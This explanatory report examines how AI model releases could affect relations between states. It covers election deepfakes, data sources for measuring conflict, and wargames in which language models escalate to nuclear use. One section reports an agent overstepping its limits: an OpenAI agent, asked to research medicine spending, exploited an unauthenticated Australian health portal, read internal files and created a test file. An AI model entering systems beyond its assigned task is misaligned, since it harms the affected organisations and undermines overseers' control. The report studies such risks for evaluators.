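In the last days of Slovakia's 2023 election campaign, an AI-generated recording appeared in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. It spread during the official pre-election silent period, and he lost to a candidate friendlier to Russia. Boulanin and colleagues call the case a blueprint for election interference, but they note that nobody has established whether the clip decided the result or whether Russia was directly involved in making it. An evaluator would need evidence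 on both points, and on whether Slovak foreign policy changed because of the result, before counting it as an effect on relations between states.

Forgeries can also do harm after the election. If people stop trusting official information, a government may struggle to calm them after a large cyberattack, when politicians are already blaming a particular country and calling for action against it. A government could use AI to detect forgeries and publish corrections in several languages, but that helps only if people still believe the corrections.

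Advice to officials is harder to observe, because a minister rarely announces that a chatbot helped with a decision. Boulanin and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI become more likely to accept advice that serves someone else's interests. If many governments consult the same model, its mistakes could also spread among them without anyone intending it.

Allies that rely on the same model could make the same mistakes and be less likely to notice them. Suppose two allies are watching a third country's military exercise, and each has an adviser with a 10% chance of mistaking it for preparation for an attack. If the advisers' errors are independent, both allies are wrong in 1% of cases. In another 18%, only one is wrong, and their disagreement gives them a reason to check again. If both allies instead use one model with the same error rate, and it always gives them the same answer, they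 are both wrong in 10% of cases and never disagree. Simulated crises can show what a model recommends, but the size of this effect also depends on how many ministries use it.

Rival governments might benefit from consulting the same model. Two governments arguing over a ceasefire, for example, could ask it to translate the text and list the points on which their readings differ. This would be useful only if both trusted the model, which is unlikely if one suspects that the other controls its developer.

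### The OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as browsing websites or running code. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model as an agent and had asked it to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the fullest timeline, drawing on emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

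The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a public portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public interface without an account or password. The agent listed files, read parts of the internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Most accounts date this to 18 June, though it was already early on the 19th in eastern Australia.

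OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity. On 10 September it emailed an inbox for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff saw the message the next afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact as "low" and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September, a day after a minister's aide began to worry that OpenAI might make the incident public first.

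Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly, and the news reached Australia on 24 September. He had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of his "extreme concern", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation. Albanese's deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

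On 6 October a parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who opened with an apology. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said that OpenAI would notify victims immediately in future, and the company had told New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours the week before.

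Albanese announced on 10 November that Australia would create an AI safety regulator that could impose fines. Its standards would require companies to report incidents quickly, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). It was still unclear whether OpenAI's breach had broken any Australian law. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

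So far, Australia has treated the breach mainly as a dispute with a company. The breach added to friction with the United States, which had already criticised Australian rules for technology firms, but the new regulator would oversee developers of advanced models from any country. Earlier in 2026, Albanese had announced an office to coordinate AI oversight, so some new regulation might have come without the breach.

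An evaluator who started counting at a model's release would have missed the case, because OpenAI had not released the model. For this route, the count should start when a developer first gives an agent access to the internet. It also has to run for months, because the Australian public learned of the breach 98 days after it happened, and OpenAI had not told the government for the first 84 of those days.

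The number of reported incidents is a poor guide to the number that occur. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Services Australia might never have found the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. If other developers searched their records as thoroughly, the number of known incidents could rise even while agents' behaviour improved.

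### How confident are the experts?

Boulanin and colleagues asked experts from government, universities, civil society and industry to rate their concern about misuse of AI from 0 to 5. Fourteen of 15 gave the highest rating to political uses such as deception and surveillance. Nine of 15 gave it to cyberattacks, and one of 14 to physical attacks. These are ratings of concern from a small, invited group, so an evaluator can't use them as probabilities.

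The experts largely agreed that people will misuse AI, but disagreed about how much harm this would do. They disagreed about both the likelihood and the harm of accidents and structural effects, because these estimates depend on assumptions about how quickly AI will improve and how widely people will adopt it. AI researchers tended to emphasise the new things a model makes possible, while experts in a particular field tended to compare it with earlier technologies and see less change.

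Kempkey and colleagues try to be more exact about one set of routes, which run from smaller conflicts, such as civil wars and proxy wars, to catastrophe. Their model of direct escalation is

P = R(conflict) × R(involvement) × R(escalation) × (1 − R(de-escalation))

The formula multiplies four terms: the rate of smaller conflicts, the chance that great powers back opposite sides, the chance that this creates pressure to escalate, and the chance that efforts to calm the situation fail. The result is presented as the probability of a great-power war given a smaller conflict, but because the first term is a rate, the product is closer to the rate of great-power wars that begin this way.

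They judge it "likely" that an increase in small conflicts will raise the risk of war between great powers as AI advances. Their judgements use a scale from British intelligence, on which "likely" means roughly 55% to 75%. Their confidence is moderate for two of the three routes to terrorism and lowest for the third, in which AI helps armed groups work together. They consider the routes to a loss of control over AI too speculative for a formula.

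All these judgements assume that smaller states and armed groups will get access to capable AI. They also concern only the direction of a change. A "highly likely" increase might be tiny, so an evaluator can't use the paper to estimate the size of an effect.

### A chain of five links

The Medicare breach did little damage, and the victim was an ally of OpenAI's home country. The table below instead shows how a developer's release of an agent could lead to a crisis between its country and a rival state within two years. The probabilities are invented, and each assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The last column gives the range for the probability of the whole chain up to that point if every estimate could be 1.5 times too high or too low.

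| Link | Probability | Chain so far | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent enters a sensitive government network in the rival state | 50% | 50% | 33% to 75% |
| The rival detects it before the developer reports it | 40% | 20% | 9% to 45% |
| The rival concludes that the developer's government ordered it | 30% | 6% | 1.8% to 20% |
| The rival retaliates | 40% | 2.4% | 0.5% to 12% |
| The retaliation leads to an international crisis | 20% | 0.48% | 0.06% to 3.6% |

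The probability of a crisis is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0048, or about 1 in 200. The range gets narrower in percentage points because each added link makes the outcome less likely, but it gets much wider relative to the estimate. The top of the range is 2.25 times the bottom after one link and 58 times after five, so the true risk could be from about 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 27.

These extremes assume that all five estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the typical error for the whole chain is a factor of 1.5^√5, or about 2.5, which gives a range of roughly 0.2% to 1.2%. Assuming independence is optimistic if one person made all the estimates, since someone who exaggerates the first danger may well exaggerate the others.

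The links can also depend on each other. Suppose relations between the two countries are tense half the time and calm the other half. In tense periods the last three links have probabilities of 50%, 60% and 35%, and in calm periods 10%, 20% and 5%. The averages are the same 30%, 40% and 20% as in the table. But the three probabilities multiply to 10.5% in tense periods and 0.1% in calm ones, which averages 5.3%. Multiplying that by the 20% for the first two links gives a 1.06% risk of a crisis, more than double the original figure. Kempkey and colleagues recommend estimating such models for particular pairs or groups of countries, which avoids part of this error.

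Even if the figure for the chain is correct, it includes risk that would exist without the release, because other developers' agents could cause the same crisis. If the probability of the first link were 40% without the release, instead of 50%, and the other figures in the table stayed the same, the risk of a crisis would be 0.38% instead of 0.48%. The release would then have added about 0.1 percentage points, a fifth of the total risk from this route.

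## Which outcomes should be measured?

A crisis like the one at the end of that chain is too rare to be the only measure, so an evaluator also needs to count earlier signs, such as export controls and government contracts. Good data exist for wars, but the main records of crises and lesser military disputes stop before GPT-4 appeared. The evaluator would have to collect much of the data on early signs from scratch.

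### Wars, disputes and crises

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, counts armed conflicts. Its main list includes any fight over territory or control of a government in which at least one side is a state and at least 25 people die in battle in a calendar year. UCDP classifies a conflict between governments as interstate, and any listed conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year as a war.

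The latest figures, in Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), show eight interstate conflicts in 2025, up from four in 2024 and two in 2023. Both that number and the total of 65 conflicts involving at least one state are the highest since the series began in 1946. Thirteen of the 65 were wars.

ChatGPT and its rivals spread around the world in those same two years, but the conflicts, which include Russia's war against Ukraine and clashes between Thailand and Cambodia, have more obvious causes. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) attributes the increase to geopolitical rivalry, border disputes and escalation in the Middle East.

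UCDP's annual figures come out the following June, so a clash in January 2025 first appeared in them 17 months later. UCDP also publishes a provisional list of violent events every month, but it later removes some events and adds others. Estimates of deaths can differ even when they use final data. Uppsala University puts the number of people killed in organised violence in 2025 at about 244,600, while *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) gives more than 255,000 using UCDP's data.

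UCDP's count depends on deaths, which is its main weakness. The war in Ukraine, with at least 94,700 deaths in 2025, adds one to the number of interstate conflicts, and so does a border clash with 25. Hostile fire killed a single American pilot during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, so the most dangerous confrontation of the Cold War would fall below the 25-death threshold.

The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* has no such threshold. It counts disputes in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. There were about 300 between 1993 and 2001, or some 33 a year, which gives an evaluator far more cases than a handful of interstate conflicts. The data end in 2014, so a study of GPT-4 can use them only as a baseline from before general-purpose AI.

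The older records also contain many errors. Gibler, Miller and Little changed more than 72% of an earlier version to fit the project's own rules (*Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*). They proposed removing 373 disputes, almost 15% of the total, including 19 for which they could find no supporting source. Gibler and Miller later published a rival dataset, which also ends in 2014. *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Dataset, 1816-2014* (Gibler and Miller 2023) justifies the new dataset by the number of errors in the original.

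The International Crisis Behavior (ICB) data come closest to what an evaluator of AI would want, because they identify crises by what leaders believe. In *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007) consider a state to be in crisis when its leaders see a threat to basic values, know they have limited time to respond and think military hostilities are likely. A government that panicked over a rival's AI-assisted missile tracking could meet all three conditions before any fighting began.

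The latest edition of the International Crisis Behavior Project's data, Version 16, contains 512 crises from 1918 to 2021, or about five a year. Earlier researchers used the data to identify 109 one-sided crises, in which one state believed it was in a crisis and its adversary did not. This could easily happen with AI, since a country that adopts a new system may not know how threatening it looks to other countries.

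Version 16 of the ICB data ends in 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, and its codebook dates from 2025, so crises that followed GPT-4 may not appear for some time. The evaluator could apply the same three conditions to events since 2021. Two researchers should do this separately, without consulting model release dates, because they could more easily mistake a tense week for a crisis if they knew it followed a famous launch. They could then break each crisis into steps, as *Introducing the ICBe Dataset* (Douglass, Scherer and colleagues, 2022) did with ICB's written accounts, to see where an AI system might have affected events.

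Nuclear alerts are hard to measure because governments keep most changes in alert secret, and some become public only years later. An evaluator therefore can't assume that no alerts occurred in a year when none were reported.

### Newspaper indices and event data

The Geopolitical Risk (GPR) index is much faster. *Measuring Geopolitical Risk* (Caldara and Iacoviello, 2022) defines it as the monthly share of articles in ten newspapers (six American, three British and one Canadian) that are about geopolitical threats or hostile acts. An automated search finds these articles by looking for pairs of words, such as "war" within two words of "risk". The index is scaled to average 100 over 1985 to 2019. It has separate series for threats and acts, and the threats series is better for measuring AI's effect because alarm is likely to come before violence.

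Caldara and Iacoviello update the daily figures of their geopolitical risk index every Monday and the monthly figures at the start of each month. In *Where are all the stock-market bears?*, Hoffman wrote in January 2026 that the index had doubled since the previous spring. In *Iran war among the biggest geopolitical shocks in 50 years*, Ruiz reported that the weekly figure reached 350 in March, during the war with Iran, a level it had passed only four other times in half a century.

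The index measures newspaper coverage, so articles about a famous AI model could push it up or down without any government changing its behaviour. A story headed "Army launches chatbot" matches the search for escalating wars, which looks for words such as "army" close to words such as "launch". An article about the "AI arms race" that also mentions sanctions matches the search for military build-ups. But an article about companies "racing" to build AI is left out, because "racing" is on a list of excluded words, presumably to keep out sport.

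The results also depend on which newspapers are used. Bundesbank's *How do geopolitical risks affect the euro area economy?* (2026) introduces an index for the euro area that reacts much more strongly to the war in Ukraine than the original index does. Banco de España's *General and Bilateral Geopolitical Risk (GPR) Indices for 34 Economies* uses each country's own press and includes figures for the risk a country sees from particular regions. For the release of an American model, it would be more useful to know whether the Chinese or French press was alarmed than whether The New York Times was.

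Event data are meant to record what states do. Software scans news reports, identifies who did what to whom and assigns each event to a type. Each type has a fixed score, from −10 for the most hostile acts to +10 for the most cooperative. The scale is named after the political scientist Joshua Goldstein, who in 1992 asked a panel of specialists to rate kinds of events. An evaluator can add up or average each day's scores for a pair of countries.

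There is no agreed current value, because each user chooses the countries, events and weights. The scores can also be misleading. GDELT Cloud, an event-data service, gives +7 to a non-violent transfer of territory, so handing over a province under threat of invasion could count as a friendly act.

News collection is another source of error. The *Global Severity-weighted Conflict Index (GSCI)*, a daily index made from such scores, comes with a warning that holidays or faults in the software that collects the news can distort its values.

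Measures of news attention and of events are most useful together. GDELT Cloud's *Atlas GPR* measures the two separately and treats the gap between them as informative. If coverage of a possible US–China war rose after a model's release but the two governments dealt with each other as before, the model might have frightened commentators more than officials.

### Military spending, export controls and talks

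Military spending shows what governments are willing to pay for. World spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, up 2.9% after inflation (SIPRI, 2026). It fell in the United States but rose by 14% in Europe and 8.1% in Asia and Oceania. SIPRI publishes each year's national figures the following April. If a model released in March 2023 had led a government to raise its 2024 budget, the increase would have appeared in April 2025, more than two years after the release.

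Military budgets change for many reasons unrelated to AI. SIPRI's *Military expenditure* (2026) attributes the slower growth in military spending in 2025 largely to an American decision to cut spending on military aid. An evaluator would need a narrower figure to connect spending with a model, such as money for AI targeting or for hiding missile launchers from such targeting. Few governments publish budgets in that much detail.

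Export controls have a clearer link to AI, because the order usually names the technology. The evaluator can count new rules by date, country and product, and governments often publish the rules the same day. *Mutatis Mutandis Not Ceteris Paribus* (Every, 2026), a note for financial markets, gives several examples from October. The United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese organisations over stolen AI trade secrets. China banned exports of some drones and had recently restricted other technologies, including tunnel-boring machines.

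A simple count of trade restrictions would give a ban on tunnel-boring machines the same weight as a ban on advanced AI chips, so the evaluator should also record the value of the trade affected and whether the rule mentions AI. The evaluator should also check the official reasons, since a government may cite national security for a restriction mainly meant to protect an industry.

For arms control and AI talks, a study can count meetings held, agreements signed and obligations carried out, which can be very different things. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The meeting and the agreement would both count as signs of stability, though neither obliged anyone to dismantle or inspect anything. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range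 nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Its terms had fixed that date before ChatGPT existed, so its expiry can't count as an effect of AI, but the failure to replace it might have many causes.

### Early indicators

Early indicators have no standard worldwide figures. The table shows what an evaluator could collect for each country, beginning some months before a release.

| Indicator | Unit | Source | Delay | Main weakness |
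|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival-model launches | Models that pass a chosen score on a public test | Announcements and test results | Days | Developers planned many of the launches beforehand |
| Use of rival models | Monthly users or paying customers | Developers, app stores, web traffic | Weeks | Downloads of published weights reveal little about use |
| Public procurement | New government contracts for AI models | Tender notices, spending records | Weeks to months | Military contracts are often secret |
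| State-linked misuse | Groups that a developer connects to a government | Developers' threat reports | Months | The developer chooses what to look for and publish |
| Talk of an AI race | Mentions per 1,000 official speeches | Parliamentary and ministry records | Days | Speakers may only want a bigger budget |

If a country launches no AI models but its companies switch to a neighbour's model, a count of launches would miss the change. Usage figures would show it if the evaluator separates domestic models from foreign ones.

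Procurement data should include bans as well as purchases. In October 2026, according to Every, the US government ordered DeepSeek, a Chinese company's AI, removed from federal systems as a security risk. A database of new contracts would not include that order, though it is clearer evidence of distrust between the US and Chinese governments than most purchases are.

Threat reports are developers' accounts of hackers, propagandists and others they have caught misusing their products. In February 2024, OpenAI said it had closed accounts belonging to five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. As with breaches by AI agents, a higher number in the next report might only mean that the developer had looked harder. Developers can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded and run themselves, so if a model's weights are published, the data could omit the worst misuse.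 The count would be easier to interpret if developers also published how many accounts they had investigated, and how.

How often officials say "AI race" becomes a less useful measure as they get used to the phrase. The White House called its July 2025 strategy "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". Once a national plan has a title like that, officials will repeat the phrase whatever any particular developer releases. Increased use in a country whose officials had previously avoided the phrase would be more informative, especially in internal documents that a court or parliament later made public.

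### Five criteria for choosing a measure

An evaluator can judge each candidate measure by five criteria. Validity is how well it captures the outcome that matters. Sensitivity is whether a realistic effect would stand out from ordinary variation. Speed is how soon the figure is available. The link to AI is how easily someone can connect a change in the figure to a model. Resistance to manipulation depends on whether people with an interest in the result can alter the figure.

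The table applies these to one measure from each tier. The ratings are judgements.

| Criterion | Interstate conflicts (UCDP) | GPR index | Government contracts for AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | High for deadly fighting, low for bloodless crises | Medium: measures reported danger | Low: a contract may alarm nobody |
| Sensitivity | Low: only a few cases a year | Low: wars swamp smaller changes | High: a new product can go from no contracts to dozens |
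| Speed | 6 to 17 months | Days to weeks | Weeks to months |
| Link to AI | None in the count itself | Weak | Strong if the contract names the product |
| Resistance to manipulation | High | Medium: officials can raise it with public threats | Low: governments and suppliers can hide or delay contracts |

The GPR index is rated low for sensitivity because it swings widely from day to day. In *The AI-GPR Index*, Iacoviello and Tong (2026) calculated a version from three American newspapers. Its standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, was 60.6 points. If a model raised the index by five points, that would be about a twelfth of the standard deviation. Monthly averages would remove some of the noise, but they would also mix the effect of the model's release with the effects of everything else that happened that month.

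Contracts would show the effect of a release sooner, but they are the easiest of the three to manipulate. If regulators judged a developer by its sales to foreign armies, it could sell through another company and improve its record without changing anything else. The UCDP figure is much harder to distort, but almost no single release could visibly change it. It is therefore sensible to use one measure from each tier.

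### How a composite index can hide an effect

A single "stability score" can hide measures that move in opposite directions, although a minister or a company board can read it at a glance. SIPRI's 2.9% rise in world military spending is itself a composite. *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that spending outside the United States grew by 9.2%. Someone who saw only the world total could miss how quickly other countries were rearming.

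Commercial risk scores have the same problem. The consulting firm Kroll (2026) launched a risk index for businesses. It stood at 70.9 out of 100 that November, against a historical median of 50. Kroll says geopolitical, trade and energy pressures were high, while broader financial conditions had suffered less. The index is useful for a finance director, but its single number doesn't show whether states have become more likely to fight.

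With a composite, the weights can even decide whether a model looks good or bad. Suppose a new model reduces false nuclear alarms by 20% but increases border clashes by 10%. If w is the weight on false alarms and 1 − w the weight on clashes, the change in a combined danger score is

−20w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 30w

With equal weights, danger falls by 5%. It rises by 4% if false alarms get a weight of only 0.2, and doesn't change if they get a weight of one third. Whether the model appears to have made the world safer or more dangerous therefore depends on the chosen weight.

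Scores for hostile and friendly events can cancel in the same way. A month with one military attack at −10 and two agreements at +5 each scores zero, the same as a month in which nothing happened. The evaluator should publish hostile and friendly events separately. If a decision requires a single score, the evaluator should also show its parts and how much the verdict changes under other reasonable weights.

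### When an AI model does the coding

Language models can now read far more news than a team of researchers could. Iacoviello and Tong had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score 4.6 million articles from three American newspapers for geopolitical risk on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimate the cost at roughly $450. Ferrari Minesso, Lopes Mendes and colleagues (2026) have already used the results in *How US financial markets react to geopolitical shocks hitting oil supply*, published in the European Central Bank's *Economic Bulletin*.

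The model does better than a keyword search in some respects. When Iacoviello and Tong scored 1,050 of the articles themselves, they disagreed with 13.3% of the model's decisions to count an article as risky, compared with 21% for the original GPR index. Across all the articles they checked, the correlation between their scores and the model's was 0.81, where 1 would mean the scores rose and fell together perfectly. Repeated runs of the same model gave almost identical answers.

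Changing the model that codes the articles can shift the index even when the old and new models' scores are highly correlated. Iacoviello and Tong tried four OpenAI models on the same sample, found correlations of 0.86 to 0.94, and concluded that the choice of model makes little difference. But correlation mainly shows whether two models put articles in a similar order. If a new model scored every article 0.05 higher than the old one, their scores would correlate perfectly and the index would still jump.

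In the paper's own figures, GPT-4o found geopolitical risk in 26% of the articles and GPT-5 found it in 33%. If an index used GPT-4o until August 2025 and then switched to GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, the share of articles classified as showing risk would rise by about a quarter even with no change in the news. An evaluator could mistake the change of model for an effect of GPT-5 on the world.

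Keeping the old model would avoid that jump, but the company may withdraw it. *Large Language Models (2024)*, a paper on using these models in economic research, notes that commercial models keep changing and that their makers hide details of how they work. An open-weight model is safer for a long study because researchers can store a copy and run it years later.

Even a fixed model may not stay equally accurate. Iacoviello and Tong suggest that modern journalism may be easier for their model to interpret than older writing. If reporters began to write with chatbots, the change in style could itself change the scores. The model's training data may also include how older crises ended but not how the latest ones will. The model might then score articles from before and after its training cutoff differently, and that cutoff could fall close to the release under study. The evaluator should be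 especially careful about using a developer's model to judge the effects of that developer's release.

Human checks can correct much of this error. Iacoviello and Tong describe a method by Jacob Carlson and Melissa Dell that combines AI scores with a sample scored by people. In its simplest form, the correction is

corrected average = average AI score for all articles + average of (human score − AI score) for the checked sample

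In Iacoviello and Tong's check, the average score was 0.101 from people and 0.132 from the model, which gives a correction of −0.031. If the model's average for a month's articles were 0.150, the corrected figure would be 0.119. If a replacement model averaged 0.170 for that month and 0.152 for the checked sample, the correction would be −0.051 and the corrected figure would still be 0.119.

This works only if the sample includes enough articles from the period that matters. Iacoviello and Tong think their index needs little correction, because agreement between people and the AI was similar in every decade. But 1,050 articles over 66 years is about 16 a year, too few to detect a small shift around one release. To study a single release, it would be better to have people score several hundred articles from the months before and after it, without seeing the AI's scores.

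### Measures for each route

A good set of measures can show benefits as well as harm. For example, disputes between two countries can become rarer after a release, and talks can resume. A list of misuse cases can only show harm, so it needs to be paired with a measure that can also show benefits, such as how long software companies take to repair a flaw.

The table gives one measure from each tier for each of the seven routes by which a model could affect relations between states. Where it mentions crises or disputes, the evaluator would have to extend the ICB or Militarized Interstate Disputes records to the present, using the same rules as the original records.

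| Route | Early indicator | Intermediate outcome | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing and demand for rival models | Monthly users of domestic and foreign models, by country | New export controls on AI chips or models | Crises between the competing states |
| Armed forces and intelligence services | Defence contracts for the model | Spending on hiding or moving nuclear forces | Nuclear alerts |
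| Cyber attack and defence | State-linked hacking cases in threat reports | Sanctions or expulsions of diplomats over intrusions | Militarized disputes that follow an intrusion |
| Influence operations | Forgeries that investigators trace to the model | Risk from the other country in the national press | Militarized disputes between the two states |
| Advice to officials | Foreign and defence ministries' purchases of the model | Hostile and friendly events between the governments, counted separately | Crises in which officials misread a rival |
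| Dependence on foreign access | Orders that cut off foreign users | Trade retaliation or cancelled AI talks | Crises between supplier and customer states |
| Unauthorised acts by AI agents | Breach notices sent to foreign governments | Formal protests, or new agreements to report incidents | Interstate conflicts that begin with an agent's intrusion |

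## What can wargames and simulated crises show?

Records of crises and contracts show what states did, but not what they would have done without a particular AI model. Some of that missing evidence can come from wargames, in which people play the leaders of states in an invented conflict. The organiser can run the same crisis many times, give a new technology to randomly chosen teams and compare what the teams do. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including the players' experience and temperament. However, wargames are less realistic than actual crises because the players' mistakes don't kill anyone.

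People who cite such experiments as evidence about AI can easily confuse three questions:

- How does a model act when it plays a state?
- How does a model change the decisions of people who consult it?
- Would states be less stable because the model exists?

They roughly match the three levels of evaluation that Weidinger and colleagues distinguish: capability, human interaction and systemic impact.

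### An experiment that varied one technology

The best template comes from research on cyberattacks. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams to study attacks on the systems through which leaders control nuclear weapons. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed country. A neighbouring country had stirred up an uprising in one of its regions and taken control of that region. Most teams then played a more severe scenario, in which the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

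The designers randomly gave each team one of four positions: an "exploit", a vulnerability, both or neither. An exploit was a way to cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons, and a vulnerability let the neighbour do the same to the team. The descriptions of the exploit and the vulnerability used nearly the same words, and both included a high probability of success and doubt about how long the access would last.

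Each team wrote a plan and chose from 16 actions. The designers looked for nuclear attacks and for steps that could lead to them, such as putting nuclear forces on alert, letting lower-level commanders launch, automating launch or attacking the neighbour's nuclear forces.

| Team's position | Nuclear alert, milder scenario | Nuclear attack, severe scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
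| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

In the game, many players on vulnerable teams said the weakness made them more cautious about nuclear weapons, although many scholars had expected a state that feared losing control of its weapons to use them early. Some teams, however, planned to automate launches or let lower-level commanders order them, which makes an accident more likely. Players' trust in the exploit made it more dangerous. In the severe scenario, just over 30% of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans.

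If the four groups were about equal in size, each had fewer than 30 teams, so 21% is about six teams. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference between six teams and none, but it could easily explain the gap between 21% and 11%, which is only about three teams.

### Models that play a state

Early tests gave language models complete control. In 2024, for example, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had several models run invented nations. Most of the models escalated, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. But it was hard to tell whether people would have escalated less in the same position.

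*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared human experts with language models in a simulated crisis near Taiwan. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts played advisers to the American president. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same scenario in separate games, with one model simulating a whole team.

The "AI" in the experiment was a fictional automated weapon. The designers told some teams that it was accurate and others that it wasn't, and they also varied how well its crew was trained. In the second half of the game, the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to respond to a China that either wanted to escalate or didn't. China's attitude affected the experts' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no significant effect. No human team received advice from a model, so the study shows how models act compared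 with experts but not how experts act with a model's help.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. In the first half of the game, the models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also made more use of the AI weapon for targeting. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalating the crisis.

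The models were also poor at simulating how a cabinet deliberates. Their simulated players hardly argued, and it made no significant difference whether Lamparth and colleagues described them all as strict pacifists or all as aggressive sociopaths. A model can match the average choice of a group of experts without reproducing the disagreements that led to it.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play against each other in much longer crises. The two sides were nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, each led by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

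The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each action had a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only its description. The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels in its 14 games, counting a game against itself twice.

| Highest action at or above | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
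|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear strike (450) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities (850) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but the range from 450 up also includes threats, at 850 and 950. He mentions three times when a state threatened a strategic strike before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were in three different games and no strike followed, nuclear weapons were used in 17 of the 21 games. The game also had an accident rule that sometimes replaced a nuclear move with a more severe one. That rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

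No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

The scoring may explain part of this. The side that chose the more severe action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The scoring therefore rewarded escalation, which real leaders might have no reason to choose if their own cities were at risk. But the rules didn't force escalation. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

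Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one, and its median highest action rose from 175 to 900. Claude's median stayed near 850 with or without a deadline.

The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, as Payne acknowledges, and some of those encouraged nuclear use. One briefing stated that success required "decisive nuclear action", and another that "all options must be considered". Still, GPT-5.2 also reached between 450 and 725 in a contest over minerals, where the briefing didn't mention nuclear weapons. To isolate the effect of a deadline, a designer would have to run each scenario with and without one.

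### Why different tests give different pictures

In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, took a simpler approach with its Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark, which tested which actions models recommend in multiple-choice scenarios. The recommendations varied by model and by the country the model was advising.

CSIS then worked with Scale AI, a data company, on nuclear decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, varying the country and the wording. Each version was asked five times with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Every model chose nuclear use itself in under 2% of these answers,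 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

This differs from 95% partly because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides together. In the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. If each of 31 decisions had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap could come from the scoring, the pressure that builds up in a long crisis or the different versions of the models. The benchmark is newer evidence on the same subject, but it did not repeat Payne's experiment.

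A single run can prove little, because models often answer the same question differently. When an escalation question was asked five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% of cases a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. The models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences between the countries' policies, so it isn't necessarily a bias.

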